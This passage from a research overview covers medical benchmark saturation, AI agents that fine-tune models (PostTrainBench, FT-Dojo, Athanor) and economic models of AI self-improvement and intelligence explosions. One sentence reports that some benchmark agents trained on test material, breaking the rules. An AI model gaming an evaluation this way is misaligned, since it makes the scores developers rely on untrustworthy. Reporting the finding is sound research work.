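Although o1 scored near the maximum on MedQA, it did much worse on two other medical tests. It scored 44.7 percent on the text questions in *MedXpertQA*, a specialist-level test that Zuo, Qu and colleagues published in 2025. It scored 41.8 percent on OpenAI's HealthBench, and only 7.9 percent on a subset of difficult conversations. HealthBench uses realistic health conversations, and a grading model checks each reply against criteria written by physicians.

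Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. MedXpertQA's text questions have ten options, so guesses are less likely to be right, and a HealthBench reply can lose points for leaving out a detail even if its main advice is right. But later models did much better than o1 on HealthBench. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 67.2 percent on the full test and 46.2 percent on the difficult subset, so o1 had been well below the test's ceiling.

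A year later, the original HealthBench was itself barely separating OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of them on four versions of the test, with these scores out of 100:

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
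| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 1.8 points on the original test and by 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions clinicians ask in their work. Someone who looked only at the original test could conclude that medical progress had almost stopped.

OpenAI believes that the original test is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which differences in score no longer reflect real differences between models. It also found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other tests it uses internally much better. The difficult subset fits the idea of a ceiling less well, since GPT-6 Astra scored 3.5 points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

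Answer length can also create or hide a plateau. Longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for replies above 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were about a quarter shorter than GPT-5.5's. It scored 2.8 points lower than GPT-5.5 before this adjustment and 0.5 points higher after it. The 2025 scores for o1 and GPT-5 don't include the adjustment, so they can't go on the same curve as the 2026 scores.

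A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor on one health test and better on another. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses only the mental health conversations from the original test. On these, Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1 percent and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 62.0 percent, a statistically significant difference. But when OpenAI ran both models on HealthBench Professional for its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Fable 5 scored 60.9 and Opus 5 scored 56.4. Fable 5 may be weaker in mental health specifically, or the difference in length adjustment may explain part of the reversal.

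HealthBench Professional has 525 cases and deliberately includes a high share of difficult ones, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.7 doesn't mean it fails a third of ordinary requests. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 when the test came out in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical work. The tools and instructions around a model can therefore raise its score about as much as several months of model development.

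Even this test only measures written replies. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which comes closer to clinical work. An AI agent has to find information in a simulated health record system, carry out the physician's instructions and document what it did. The 100 cases cover 21 specialties and contain 670 checkpoints, some of which a program verifies in the record. With so few cases, the standard error of an agent's completion rate can be up to 5 percentage points, so the test will miss small gains from one more round of training.

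### Medical models against their own base models

If medical training had much left to add, a medical model should clearly beat the general base model it was made from. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, using ten medical language models and two that also read images. Most developers of these models had continued pretraining on medical text, often research articles from the PubMed database, and some had added medical questions and conversations. Each medical model had the same size and design as its base model, so only the medical training differed.

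The researchers chose the prompt separately for each model, because small changes in wording or layout can affect the score. They combined 11 question formats with ten sets of worked examples and, of the 110 combinations, used the one that scored best on separate validation questions. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, with repetition, and recalculated the difference between the two models' scores each time. They counted a medical model as better only if all of the middle 95 percent of these differences were above zero.

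| Questions and setup | Medical model won | No clear difference | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning on each test's training questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning on each test's training questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

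The most striking result, losses in 56.7 percent of comparisons on clinical notes, has a narrow basis. There were only 30 comparisons, from ten models on three tests, and two of those tests cover only the meaning of abbreviations in notes. Some losses also reflect the form of the answers. When the researchers forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, losses fell to 43.3 percent and wins rose to 33.3 percent.

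With prompts chosen separately for each model and only statistically significant leads counted as wins, the medical models won 9.0 percent of comparisons on medical knowledge questions without examples in the prompt. They would have won 74.2 percent if the researchers had chosen prompts to suit only the medical models and counted every lead as a win. A developer who tunes the prompt for each new round but not for the previous version could report steady progress for the same reason.

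After fine-tuning on the specific test, both the medical models and their base models did well on clinical notes, but the earlier medical training made almost no difference. On medical knowledge, that earlier training added 1.6 points on average. Training on the task itself therefore helped even where broad medical training had added little.

Medical training also seemed to add less to better base models. After fine-tuning, the two medical models based on Llama 3 won 25 and 50 percent of the knowledge comparisons, while three of the four based on the older Llama 2 won 75 percent. Jeong and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of general models often already includes PubMed articles.

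Two important limits of the study are that it used only questions with fixed answers and that it fine-tuned most models with LoRA, which can work less well than full fine-tuning. It also covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

Google's 2025 model MedGemma is a more favorable example for specialist training. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares it with its base model, Gemma 3. Medical training raised the MedQA score of the four-billion-parameter version from 50.7 to 64.4 percent and that of the 27-billion-parameter version from 74.9 to 87.7 percent. These gains of about 13 points are far too large to be noise.

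Google also trained MedGemma on medical questions and optimized the larger version to reason for longer before answering, so the gains don't come from medical knowledge alone. They weaken any general claim that medical training no longer helps, at least for small open models. They don't show that a specialist model can overtake the best general models, since o1 had already scored 96.0 percent. The larger Gemma 3 led the smaller one by 24 points before medical training and by 23 points afterwards.

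### Training that only keeps a model current

Medical guidelines change, so an unchanged model gradually becomes less accurate. Suppose 3 percent of a model's correct answers go out of date each year. A model that starts at 90 percent accuracy falls to 87.3 percent after a year, and a round of training on the new guidelines brings it back to 90. Each year's training gains 2.7 points, but the model never exceeds its original 90 percent.

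A fixed test can't measure how well fine-tuning keeps a model up to date with medical guidelines. MedQA's answer key stays the same when a guideline changes, so a model that learns the new recommendation may lose a point. A developer needs regularly updated questions to tell whether another round of fine-tuning was worthwhile.

Fine-tuning has also been an unreliable way to replace old facts. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to train five models on new facts and on changes to existing knowledge, including medical guidelines. They then asked questions that required the models to apply what they had learned. The models correctly answered 37 percent of the questions about new facts, but only 19 percent of those about changed knowledge.

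Those models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage what a model already knows. If a fact changes often, having the model look it up is usually safer than training the model on it, because the developer can replace an outdated document without retraining the model. A model that looks up current guidelines may need fewer maintenance rounds, leaving more of the training budget for skills it still lacks.

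### Dividing up the missing points

The MedQA results can be used to estimate how much of a plateau is due to the test, the method and the base model. After its three supervised rounds, Zhong and colleagues' model was 31.3 points below a perfect score.

- **The method** accounts for at least 5.3 points, the extra gain from training on a stronger model's solutions.
- **The test** accounts for at most about 4 points, because o1 missed no more than that. This assumes that o1 didn't do so well by remembering the questions.
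- **The base model** probably accounts for most of the other 22 points. The large gap between the two sizes of Gemma 3 supports this, but a better method might recover some of these points too.

The proportions are very different for a leading model. Faulty questions may explain about a third of the 4 points that o1 missed on MedQA, and chance alone could move its score by a point in either direction. Another round of training could hardly produce a convincing gain on this test, even if it made the model much better at medicine. The 12.9-point rise on HealthBench Professional suggests that leading models still had a lot of room to improve in 2026. But that rise came from new general models, so it doesn't show that repeatedly fine-tuning one model on medicine would have achieved the same.

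## What happens when AI agents run the fine-tuning?

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose the data, the training method and when to stop. AI agents can now make these choices. An agent here is a language model with software tools, so it can search for data, write and run training code, read the results and decide what to try next.

Automation can affect repeated fine-tuning in three ways: each round can become cheaper, the model can reach the same plateau sooner, or the plateau itself can rise. Suppose a model starts at 60 percent, can reach at most 88 percent with a given method, and covers half of the remaining distance in each round. If a round takes $d$ days, the score after $t$ days is

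$$88 - 28 \times 0.5^{t/d}.$$

A team that needs 30 days per round reaches 84.5 percent after 90 days. Agents that need three days per round reach the same score in nine days. By day 90 they are almost at the limit of 88 percent and lead by 3.5 points, but this lead shrinks as the team approaches the same limit. The agents would gain a lasting lead only by raising that limit. Cheaper rounds don't change how much each round improves the model, but they make late rounds with small gains worth paying for. They also make it affordable to train models for fields too small to justify a team of specialists.

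### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well AI agents can fine-tune models. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one target test, internet access, a single H100 (a high-end AI processor) and ten hours. It gets no training data or starter code. It may use any training method but must not train on the test's questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software.

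The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test $i$ is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{maker}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i^{\text{maker}}$ is the average score of the finished versions that the models' makers released, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the base models before any fine-tuning. A point in competition mathematics, where the makers' versions lead by 27.5 points, counts about three times as much as a point in function calling, where they lead by 83.5.

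| | Weighted score | Health advice | Function calling | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% |
| Base models with example prompts | 18.1% | 19.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% |
| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 18.8% | 75.9% | 41.0% |
| Makers' own versions | 51.1% | 43.3% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

With these weights, the agent's progress from 7.5 towards 51.1 equals the average share of the gap that it closed across the seven tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, that share is

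$$\frac{23.2 - 7.5}{51.1 - 7.5} \approx 36\%.$$

The second row of the table shows the base models without any training. Their prompts included a few solved questions and left out the conversation format, which the models had not yet learned. This closed 24 percent of the gap. The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher, but function calling alone contributed 5.5 points to that lead. On the other six tests together, they did slightly worse than the base models with example prompts. Much of the rest of what the agent achieved may therefore have been the familiar first-round gain from teaching a model to answer in the right form. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30 percent this way.

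The health test shows the same thing for medicine. It uses 245 longer conversations from HealthBench, chosen to be relatively easy, and GPT-5-mini grades the replies. None of the agents did better than the example prompts, which scored 19.1 percent. Opus 4.6 averaged 18.8 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the two scores can't be distinguished. The makers' versions of the same base models scored more than 24 points higher, so neither the base models nor the test can explain why the agents did no better.

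In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to program. The model initially solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent first tried to train it on 203,178 examples, but the job hit a time limit after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7 percent of 150 problems. In its last hour, the agent trained on 30,000 examples for two epochs and reached 37.3 percent. The first completed round added more than three times as much as the second.

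Some runs in the benchmark were invalid because agents trained on test material, and Rank and colleagues gave those runs the base model's score.

### Proposal, trial and diagnosis

In PostTrainBench, the agent organizes its own work. For *FT-Dojo*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead built an agent around a fixed three-stage loop and tested it on 13 tasks in five fields: mathematics, patent examination, chemistry, finance and questions about tables. The agent runs on GPT-5.2 and fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model for up to 12 hours, with at most 2,000 training examples per task.

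1. **Proposal.** The agent starts from the best setup so far, reads short summaries of earlier attempts, and writes a plan for the data and the training settings.
2. **Trial.** It checks the code and the data format and does a very short training run. Full training starts only if these checks succeed, so that a broken script doesn't use up hours of computing.
3. **Diagnosis.** It studies the scores, the course of the training and a sample of wrong answers, and records what it learned for the next proposal.

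The agent averaged 8.77 loops per task, with an improvement rate of 24 percent. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with the same training tools, averaged 3.69 loops, with a rate of 17 percent. If the improvement rate is the share of loops that beat the best earlier result, the first agent found about two improvements per task and OpenHands found fewer than one.

The averages combine runs that progressed very differently. On a chemistry task that involves editing molecules, validation accuracy rose from 2 to 56 percent over about ten loops. But the agent's first attempt had damaged the model's vocabulary, and the model had scored 22 percent on the test before any training, so roughly 20 of those 54 points only repaired the damage. The final model scored 53 percent on the test, still a large gain over the original 22.

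Seven loops brought no net gain on a patent task in which the model has to find the paragraph that justifies rejecting a claim. The agent tried a series of general techniques without finding out what was wrong, and accuracy once fell to 8 percent. The model it submitted still scored 44 percent on the test, up from 34 percent before training. Either the first loop had already supplied that gain, or some of it was luck, since the test has only 100 questions.

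The most prominent result, 13.3 percent in competition mathematics where every other method scored zero, amounts to two correct answers out of 15.

### Cheaper rounds

Automation can replace most of the labor in a round, and the agents' work is already cheap. Calls to the language model cost $4.62 in the programming run above, and the iterations in FT-Dojo averaged $5.73 per task. Processor time for a ten-hour PostTrainBench run costs up to about $30.

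Larger projects show more clearly that once agents do the labor, the cost of a round is mostly computing power. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 32 processors and told them to improve the small model Qwen3-4B-Base as far as they could. The campaign lasted 104 hours and cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own computing made up 9 percent. The agents spent 87 percent of the time waiting for jobs to finish, while processors stood idle waiting for an agent less than 1 percent of the time. A faster or cheaper agent would therefore have saved very little.

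Smaller models can also act as the agents. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had leading models run fine-tuning projects on tasks from a collection of 281, and kept 324 successful sessions. They then fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion parameters on the records. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above the 27.80 that GPT-5.5 achieved in the same setup. A nine-billion-parameter model improved from 7.72 to 16.46. Like the students in earlier experiments, these models learned from stronger ones, so the method makes existing skill cheaper to use but doesn't show that agents can train themselves to a new level.

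In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents experiment with the code that trains a small language model from scratch. They found about 20 changes that together made training about 11 percent more efficient. This lowers the cost of every later pretraining run, but not of fine-tuning. ReclAIm, a 2025 system for medical imaging, monitors image classifiers and retrains them when their performance deteriorates. This retraining is the maintenance described in the previous section, and the main benefit of automating it is that it becomes practical for many classifiers at once.

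### Faster arrival at the same plateau

Agents work through early rounds quickly. Rank and colleagues varied the time limit and found that agents reached 10 to 12 percent after just one hour, up from 7.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours and scored 17.1 percent at ten hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten and scored 19.7 percent. They also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. How long a model keeps improving therefore depends partly on how long the agent keeps working, and not only on when the gains saturate.

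In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents rarely change strategy, which helps to explain why additional hours bring so little. Strategy here means the training method, the source of the data or the order of the training stages, and it changed in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1 percent). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of a model's parameters, and OpenAI's Codex CLI by training a small part of them. Both then adjusted details such as the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

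Within one strategy, the gains came early. In one run, four successive versions raised a model's score in school mathematics from 10 to 65 percent in the first four hours. In a separate experiment, Lim and colleagues measured progress against the amount of text the agent processed, and found that about 90 percent of the improvement in school mathematics came in the first half of that text. In programming, the score rose 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. Agents of this kind reach the usual diminishing returns within hours, and further gains are small.

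None of these experiments timed a human team on the same task, so they don't show how much faster the agents were. The strongest evidence of the agents' speed is indirect. In a few cases, an agent with ten hours on one processor matched or beat the result of the model makers' own training, which used far more computing.

### A higher plateau

Those few cases are narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91 percent, while Hugging Face's own version scored 84. An agent's version of Gemma also beat Google's in science by 33 to 31 percent, but on a test of 448 questions that gap could easily be chance. The function-calling leads are real, but the agents trained for a single test, while Google and Hugging Face had trained their models for conversation, reasoning, safety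 and much else. The leads therefore don't show that agents have found a better way to train.

FT-Dojo compares agents with people who had the same narrow goal. Its agent did best on 10 of the 13 tasks, ahead of experienced practitioners who cleaned the data with fixed rules and adjusted the settings by hand. But the human standard was low, because on seven tasks the practitioners' model did worse than the one they had started from. In molecule editing, its score fell from 22 percent to zero. On the finance exam, where the training questions were already clean, the practitioners scored 71.7 and the agent 67.5.

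Scores have clearly risen as agents have improved. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 percent two months later, and Opus 4.6 then scored 23.2 percent. In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9 percent. By November 2026, Gao and colleagues had measured 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

These scores are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark has gone through several versions and Rank and colleagues plan to replace tests as models master them. Gao and colleagues also gave the agents ready-made instructions for planning and training, and downloaded useful data for them in advance. This help probably explains little of the rise, since GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in their setup and 27.2 in the official one.

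Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after five hours, but later agents with the same time limit got much more out of small base models. Opus 4.5 had therefore plateaued because it had run out of improvements it could find, even though the base models could still learn more.

Lim and colleagues tested this more directly with Opus 4.6. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and a second agent that examined each trained model. On three tests, the first agent closed 75.1 percent of the gap to the maker's version, up from 48.6 percent. It adopted all 22 technical fixes the second agent suggested, but none of the 21 suggestions for a different strategy.

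The researchers then took one finished run for each test, went back to a point in the middle, and told the agent to switch to a strategy they chose. With the same time remaining, the redirected run beat the original on all three tests, by 17.44 points in school mathematics. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. Because there were only three runs, and the researchers picked both the moment and the alternative, we can't infer from the 17-point gain how much switching usually helps. The comparison does show that the same agent could get a better result from the same half-trained model.

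The four agents in Athanor did change methods. They had newer models, far more computing power and starter code for several of the methods. Their score is the average of six tests covering mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step tasks. The table traces the earlier models that led to the one they finally submitted.

| Stage | Best score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
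| Base model | 16.1 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public examples of reasoning | 49.7 | 33.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 12.0 |
| Averaging the parameters of several agents' models | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| Training on the model's own shortest correct answers | 66.1 | 0.6 |

Each new method improved the score, but by less than the one before, and the cost per point rose. Up to a score of 50, $1,000 bought about 31 points. Between 50 and 60 it bought about eight, and above 60 it bought less than one.

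In a final measurement that allowed longer answers, the submitted model scored 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Qwen, the model's maker, had released for general use. On a second set of tests kept secret from the agents, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the agents matched a professional team's result for a general model. No agent in PostTrainBench had come close to that on average. The agents' model was better than Qwen's release at tasks with many steps and worse at logic and mathematics.

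This doesn't show that agents can push a model past the level people reach. A stronger model had produced much of the public data the agents used. Qwen's reasoning version of the same model was also still far ahead, scoring 80.5 on the first set of tests and 63.0 on the second, although Qwen could use its own larger models to help train it.

Zhou and colleagues trace the slowdown to the first hour, when all four agents independently chose the same collection of reasoning examples as their main data source. None of them compared it with another source under equal conditions, and they looked at 43 of the 447 available data sets. At hour 36, one agent noticed how much the team's models had in common and started afresh with other data. Its new model stayed near a score of 55 when the team's best was near 62, and the agent abandoned it. In the last two days, the agents added no new data to the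 submitted model. They were combining closely related models, and the returns shrank as they do when a single model learns from its own answers.

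## How does saturation on each task affect growth?

When agents run out of improvements on one task, a developer can move them to another. Whether total output then keeps growing depends on how fast new tasks appear, as a toy model can show.

Suppose an AI system that does a task perfectly produces output worth $v$ a year. It starts out useless at the task, and one round of training each year closes half of the remaining gap. After $k$ rounds, the task yields

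$$v(1 - 0.5^k).$$

That is 50 percent of $v$ after one round, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three. The task never yields more than $v$, however many rounds follow.

Now let $m$ new tasks open every year, each getting its first round in the year it opens. Adding up the tasks of every age gives total output after $t$ years:

$$Y_t = mv(t - 1 + 0.5^t).$$

The last term soon becomes negligible, and output then rises by about $mv$ a year. With ten new tasks a year, each worth one million dollars, output is 90 million dollars in year 10 and grows by 11 percent in the following year. In year 50 it is 490 million and grows by 2 percent, and in year 100 it is 990 million and grows by 1 percent. Output keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

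To keep growing at a steady percentage rate, a system needs new tasks in proportion to the number it has already learned. To grow by 10 percent in a year, a system that has learned 100 tasks needs 10 new ones, and one that has learned 10,000 needs 1,000. A fixed number of new tasks each year would also be enough if each year's tasks were worth 10 percent more than the previous year's.

Faster saturation on each task raises the level of output once, but the supply of new tasks sets the long-run growth rate. If the number of tasks grows by 10 percent a year and each round closes half the gap, the average task yields about 92 percent of $v$, since most tasks have already had several rounds. If each round closed 90 percent of the gap, the average would be 99 percent. Output would be about 8 percent higher, but it would still grow by 10 percent a year.

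### Better products and new products

Growth economists have long distinguished between improving existing products and adding new ones. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, research only adds new designs for capital goods and never improves old ones. Growth continues at a steady percentage because Romer assumed that every design adds to the knowledge researchers can use, so doubling the number of existing designs doubles the number of new ones each year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that each product's share of spending in such a model shrinks towards zero while the amount spent on it stays the same. Similarly, a saturated task keeps producing $v$ while its share of the growing total shrinks.

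Alwyn Young's 1998 model includes both research that improves existing products and research that creates new ones. A larger population supports more products, which spreads researchers over more of them, so each product improves no faster than before. Long-run growth per person comes from products getting better, and Young put no ceiling on how good they can get. If every product had a ceiling, that source of growth would eventually end, leaving new products as the only source.

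Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper began an older line of work on learning by doing. According to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. He was also struck by a 1936 finding that the labor needed to build the $N$th airframe is proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, so each halving of the labor takes eight times as many airframes. Robert Solow's book *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’* combines this continuous improvement with separate, discrete innovations. Repeated fine-tuning looks like continuous improvement, while a new base model looks more like a discrete innovation.

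### When everything else still has to be done

The invented model adds up tasks as if each were worth the same whatever happens to the others. In many jobs, a task is useful only together with the rest of the work. Suppose that writing reports takes 5 percent of the working time in a hospital and staff use any time they save to treat more patients, who need all the other work as well. If AI makes report writing $x$ times as fast, the hospital's output is multiplied by

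$$\frac{1}{0.95 + 0.05/x}.$$

Doubling the speed of reporting raises the hospital's output by 2.6 percent, and a tenfold speed-up raises it by 4.7 percent. Even if reports took no time at all, output would rise by only $1/0.95 - 1$, or about 5.3 percent. After the tenfold speed-up, the AI could still be improving quickly at its task with little effect on the hospital's output, because reports take only about half a percent of working time. Making them another 1 percent faster raises output by about 0.005 percent.

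Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to whole economies. They take it from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture is the standard example, and the paper adds manufacturing. Slower sectors, perhaps including many services, take a growing share. Growth is therefore limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

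By the same arithmetic, each saturated task makes the remaining ones more valuable to automate. Suppose the hospital's work consists of 20 tasks that each take 5 percent of the time, and AI cuts the time they take to zero, one task after another. The first raises output by 5.3 percent, the tenth by another 10 percent, and the nineteenth doubles it. But if nobody can speed up the twentieth task, output stops at 20 times its original level.

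Research also consists of many tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on progress in any field depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. These factors can differ greatly between fields. A program that speeds up other software can be tested in minutes, but a new cancer drug needs clinical trials, which take years even if AI designed the drug in an afternoon.

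### When one improvement speeds up the next

So far, improvements have raised output without changing how quickly the next improvement arrives. A better medical model fits this description fairly well because it can help a hospital treat more patients, but diagnosing patients doesn't train its successor. A better research model can both raise output and find better training methods, which then produce a still better research model.

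Growth economists often describe such feedback with an equation for the level of technology, $S$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

The left side is the speed at which $S$ rises, and $c$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing by $S$ gives the percentage growth rate, $c\,S^{-\beta}$, so everything depends on $\beta$:

- If $\beta$ is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances, because each further percent is harder to find than the last. $S$ still rises without limit.
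- If $\beta$ is exactly zero, progress makes further progress easier just fast enough to keep the growth rate constant.
- If $\beta$ is below zero, the growth rate rises with every improvement, and the equation predicts an infinite $S$ at a finite date.

The table starts every case at $S = 1$ with 10 percent growth a year.

| $\beta$ | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
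| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 | Infinite |

When $\beta$ is 1, technology gains the same amount each year, like the system that gets ten new tasks a year. When $\beta$ is 0, it grows like the system whose tasks multiply in proportion. The four cases are still close together after five years, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a short record of AI progress.

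Where could a negative value come from, if ideas usually get harder to find? *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, explains a common answer. The standard equation also includes research effort, $L$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose AI does all the research, and $S$ measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling $S$ then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $S$. Substituting this into the equation changes the exponent of $S$ from $1-\beta$ to $1-(\beta-\lambda)$.

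Automation therefore replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - \lambda$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the difference is −0.2 and progress speeds up. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, the difference is 0.3 and the growth rate still falls even though AI does all the research, so full automation alone isn't enough for an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that this equation includes growth in the amount of AI labor but not in its intelligence, so it may understate what automated research could do.

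### Narrow feedback and temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback into steps that researchers could measure. Their core loop has two. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithmic improvements faster. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Call the first elasticity $a$ and the second $b$. Their product is the strength of the loop, and with human researchers and computing power held fixed, self-sustaining acceleration requires

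$$(1-\beta) + ab > 1,$$

or simply $ab > \beta$. The feedback has to outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.7, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.5, the loop has a strength of only 0.4, and growth slows down. AI is still making research faster in this example, just not by enough. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the present loop below the threshold, though getting stronger.

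Any of these elasticities can change. If AI can write and test code but can't choose promising research questions, a shortage of people with good judgment weakens the second step. A shortage of computing power for experiments also weakens it. A shortage of good data weakens the first step, because more efficient algorithms then improve capabilities less.

The loop also depends only on abilities that help with algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call those that matter to the wider economy broad capabilities. Medical skill is mostly a broad capability, so it could saturate completely without slowing the loop. It also might not improve much if the loop sped up.

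Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement reaches them. Let $E$ be the total strength of the feedback, $(1-\beta)+ab$, now using the elasticities for narrow capabilities. Let $s$ be the percentage change in the pass-through to broad capabilities when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

$$E + s > 1.$$

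If $E = 1.2$ and $s = -0.3$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15 percent each time efficiency doubles. The pass-through falls by about 19 percent with each doubling, so broad capabilities grow about 7 percent more slowly. In this case, a hospital could see AI progress slow during an intelligence explosion in software.

Such a split is plausible because models are easiest to train on tasks whose results can be checked reliably and with little effort, including code, mathematics and many kinds of optimization. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the distinction between narrow and broad will stay so clear. For instance, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could also help in medicine.

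Even narrow acceleration can run out. One cause is the low ceilings mentioned at the start, and another is the hospital's problem, which can also appear inside model training. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in the second process cuts the total from 100 to 55 units, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Improving that process by a further 1 percent now raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 percent, down from 0.5 percent at the beginning. The feedback through this process is less than a fifth as strong as it was, although the AI is still as good at improving the process. The growth spurt resumes only if AI learns to improve the first process too.

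A related result covers ceilings in general. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and an AI improvement amplifies itself if it adds more to later research than rising difficulty takes away. Burtsev writes the number as

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{g}{\sigma},$$

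where $g$ is the gain in later research productivity and $\sigma$ is the rate at which progress gets harder. In Burtsev's main example, capability $x$ approaches a ceiling of 1 and the difficulty term is $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$. If $g$ stays at 4, then $\mathcal{R} = 2(1-x)$. It starts at 2, falls to 1 when AI is halfway to the ceiling, and keeps falling. AI continues to improve after the halfway point, but its improvements no longer amplify one another.

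The halfway point depends on the chosen numbers, but amplification must end somewhere before a fixed ceiling as long as $g$ has an upper limit and difficulty grows without bound near the ceiling. A new model architecture could raise the ceiling and start the process again. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress but leaves $\mathcal{R}$ unchanged, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is amplifying itself.

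### The condition for explosive growth

A loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth on its own can become strong enough in combination with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. The paper defines explosive growth as a growth rate that keeps rising.

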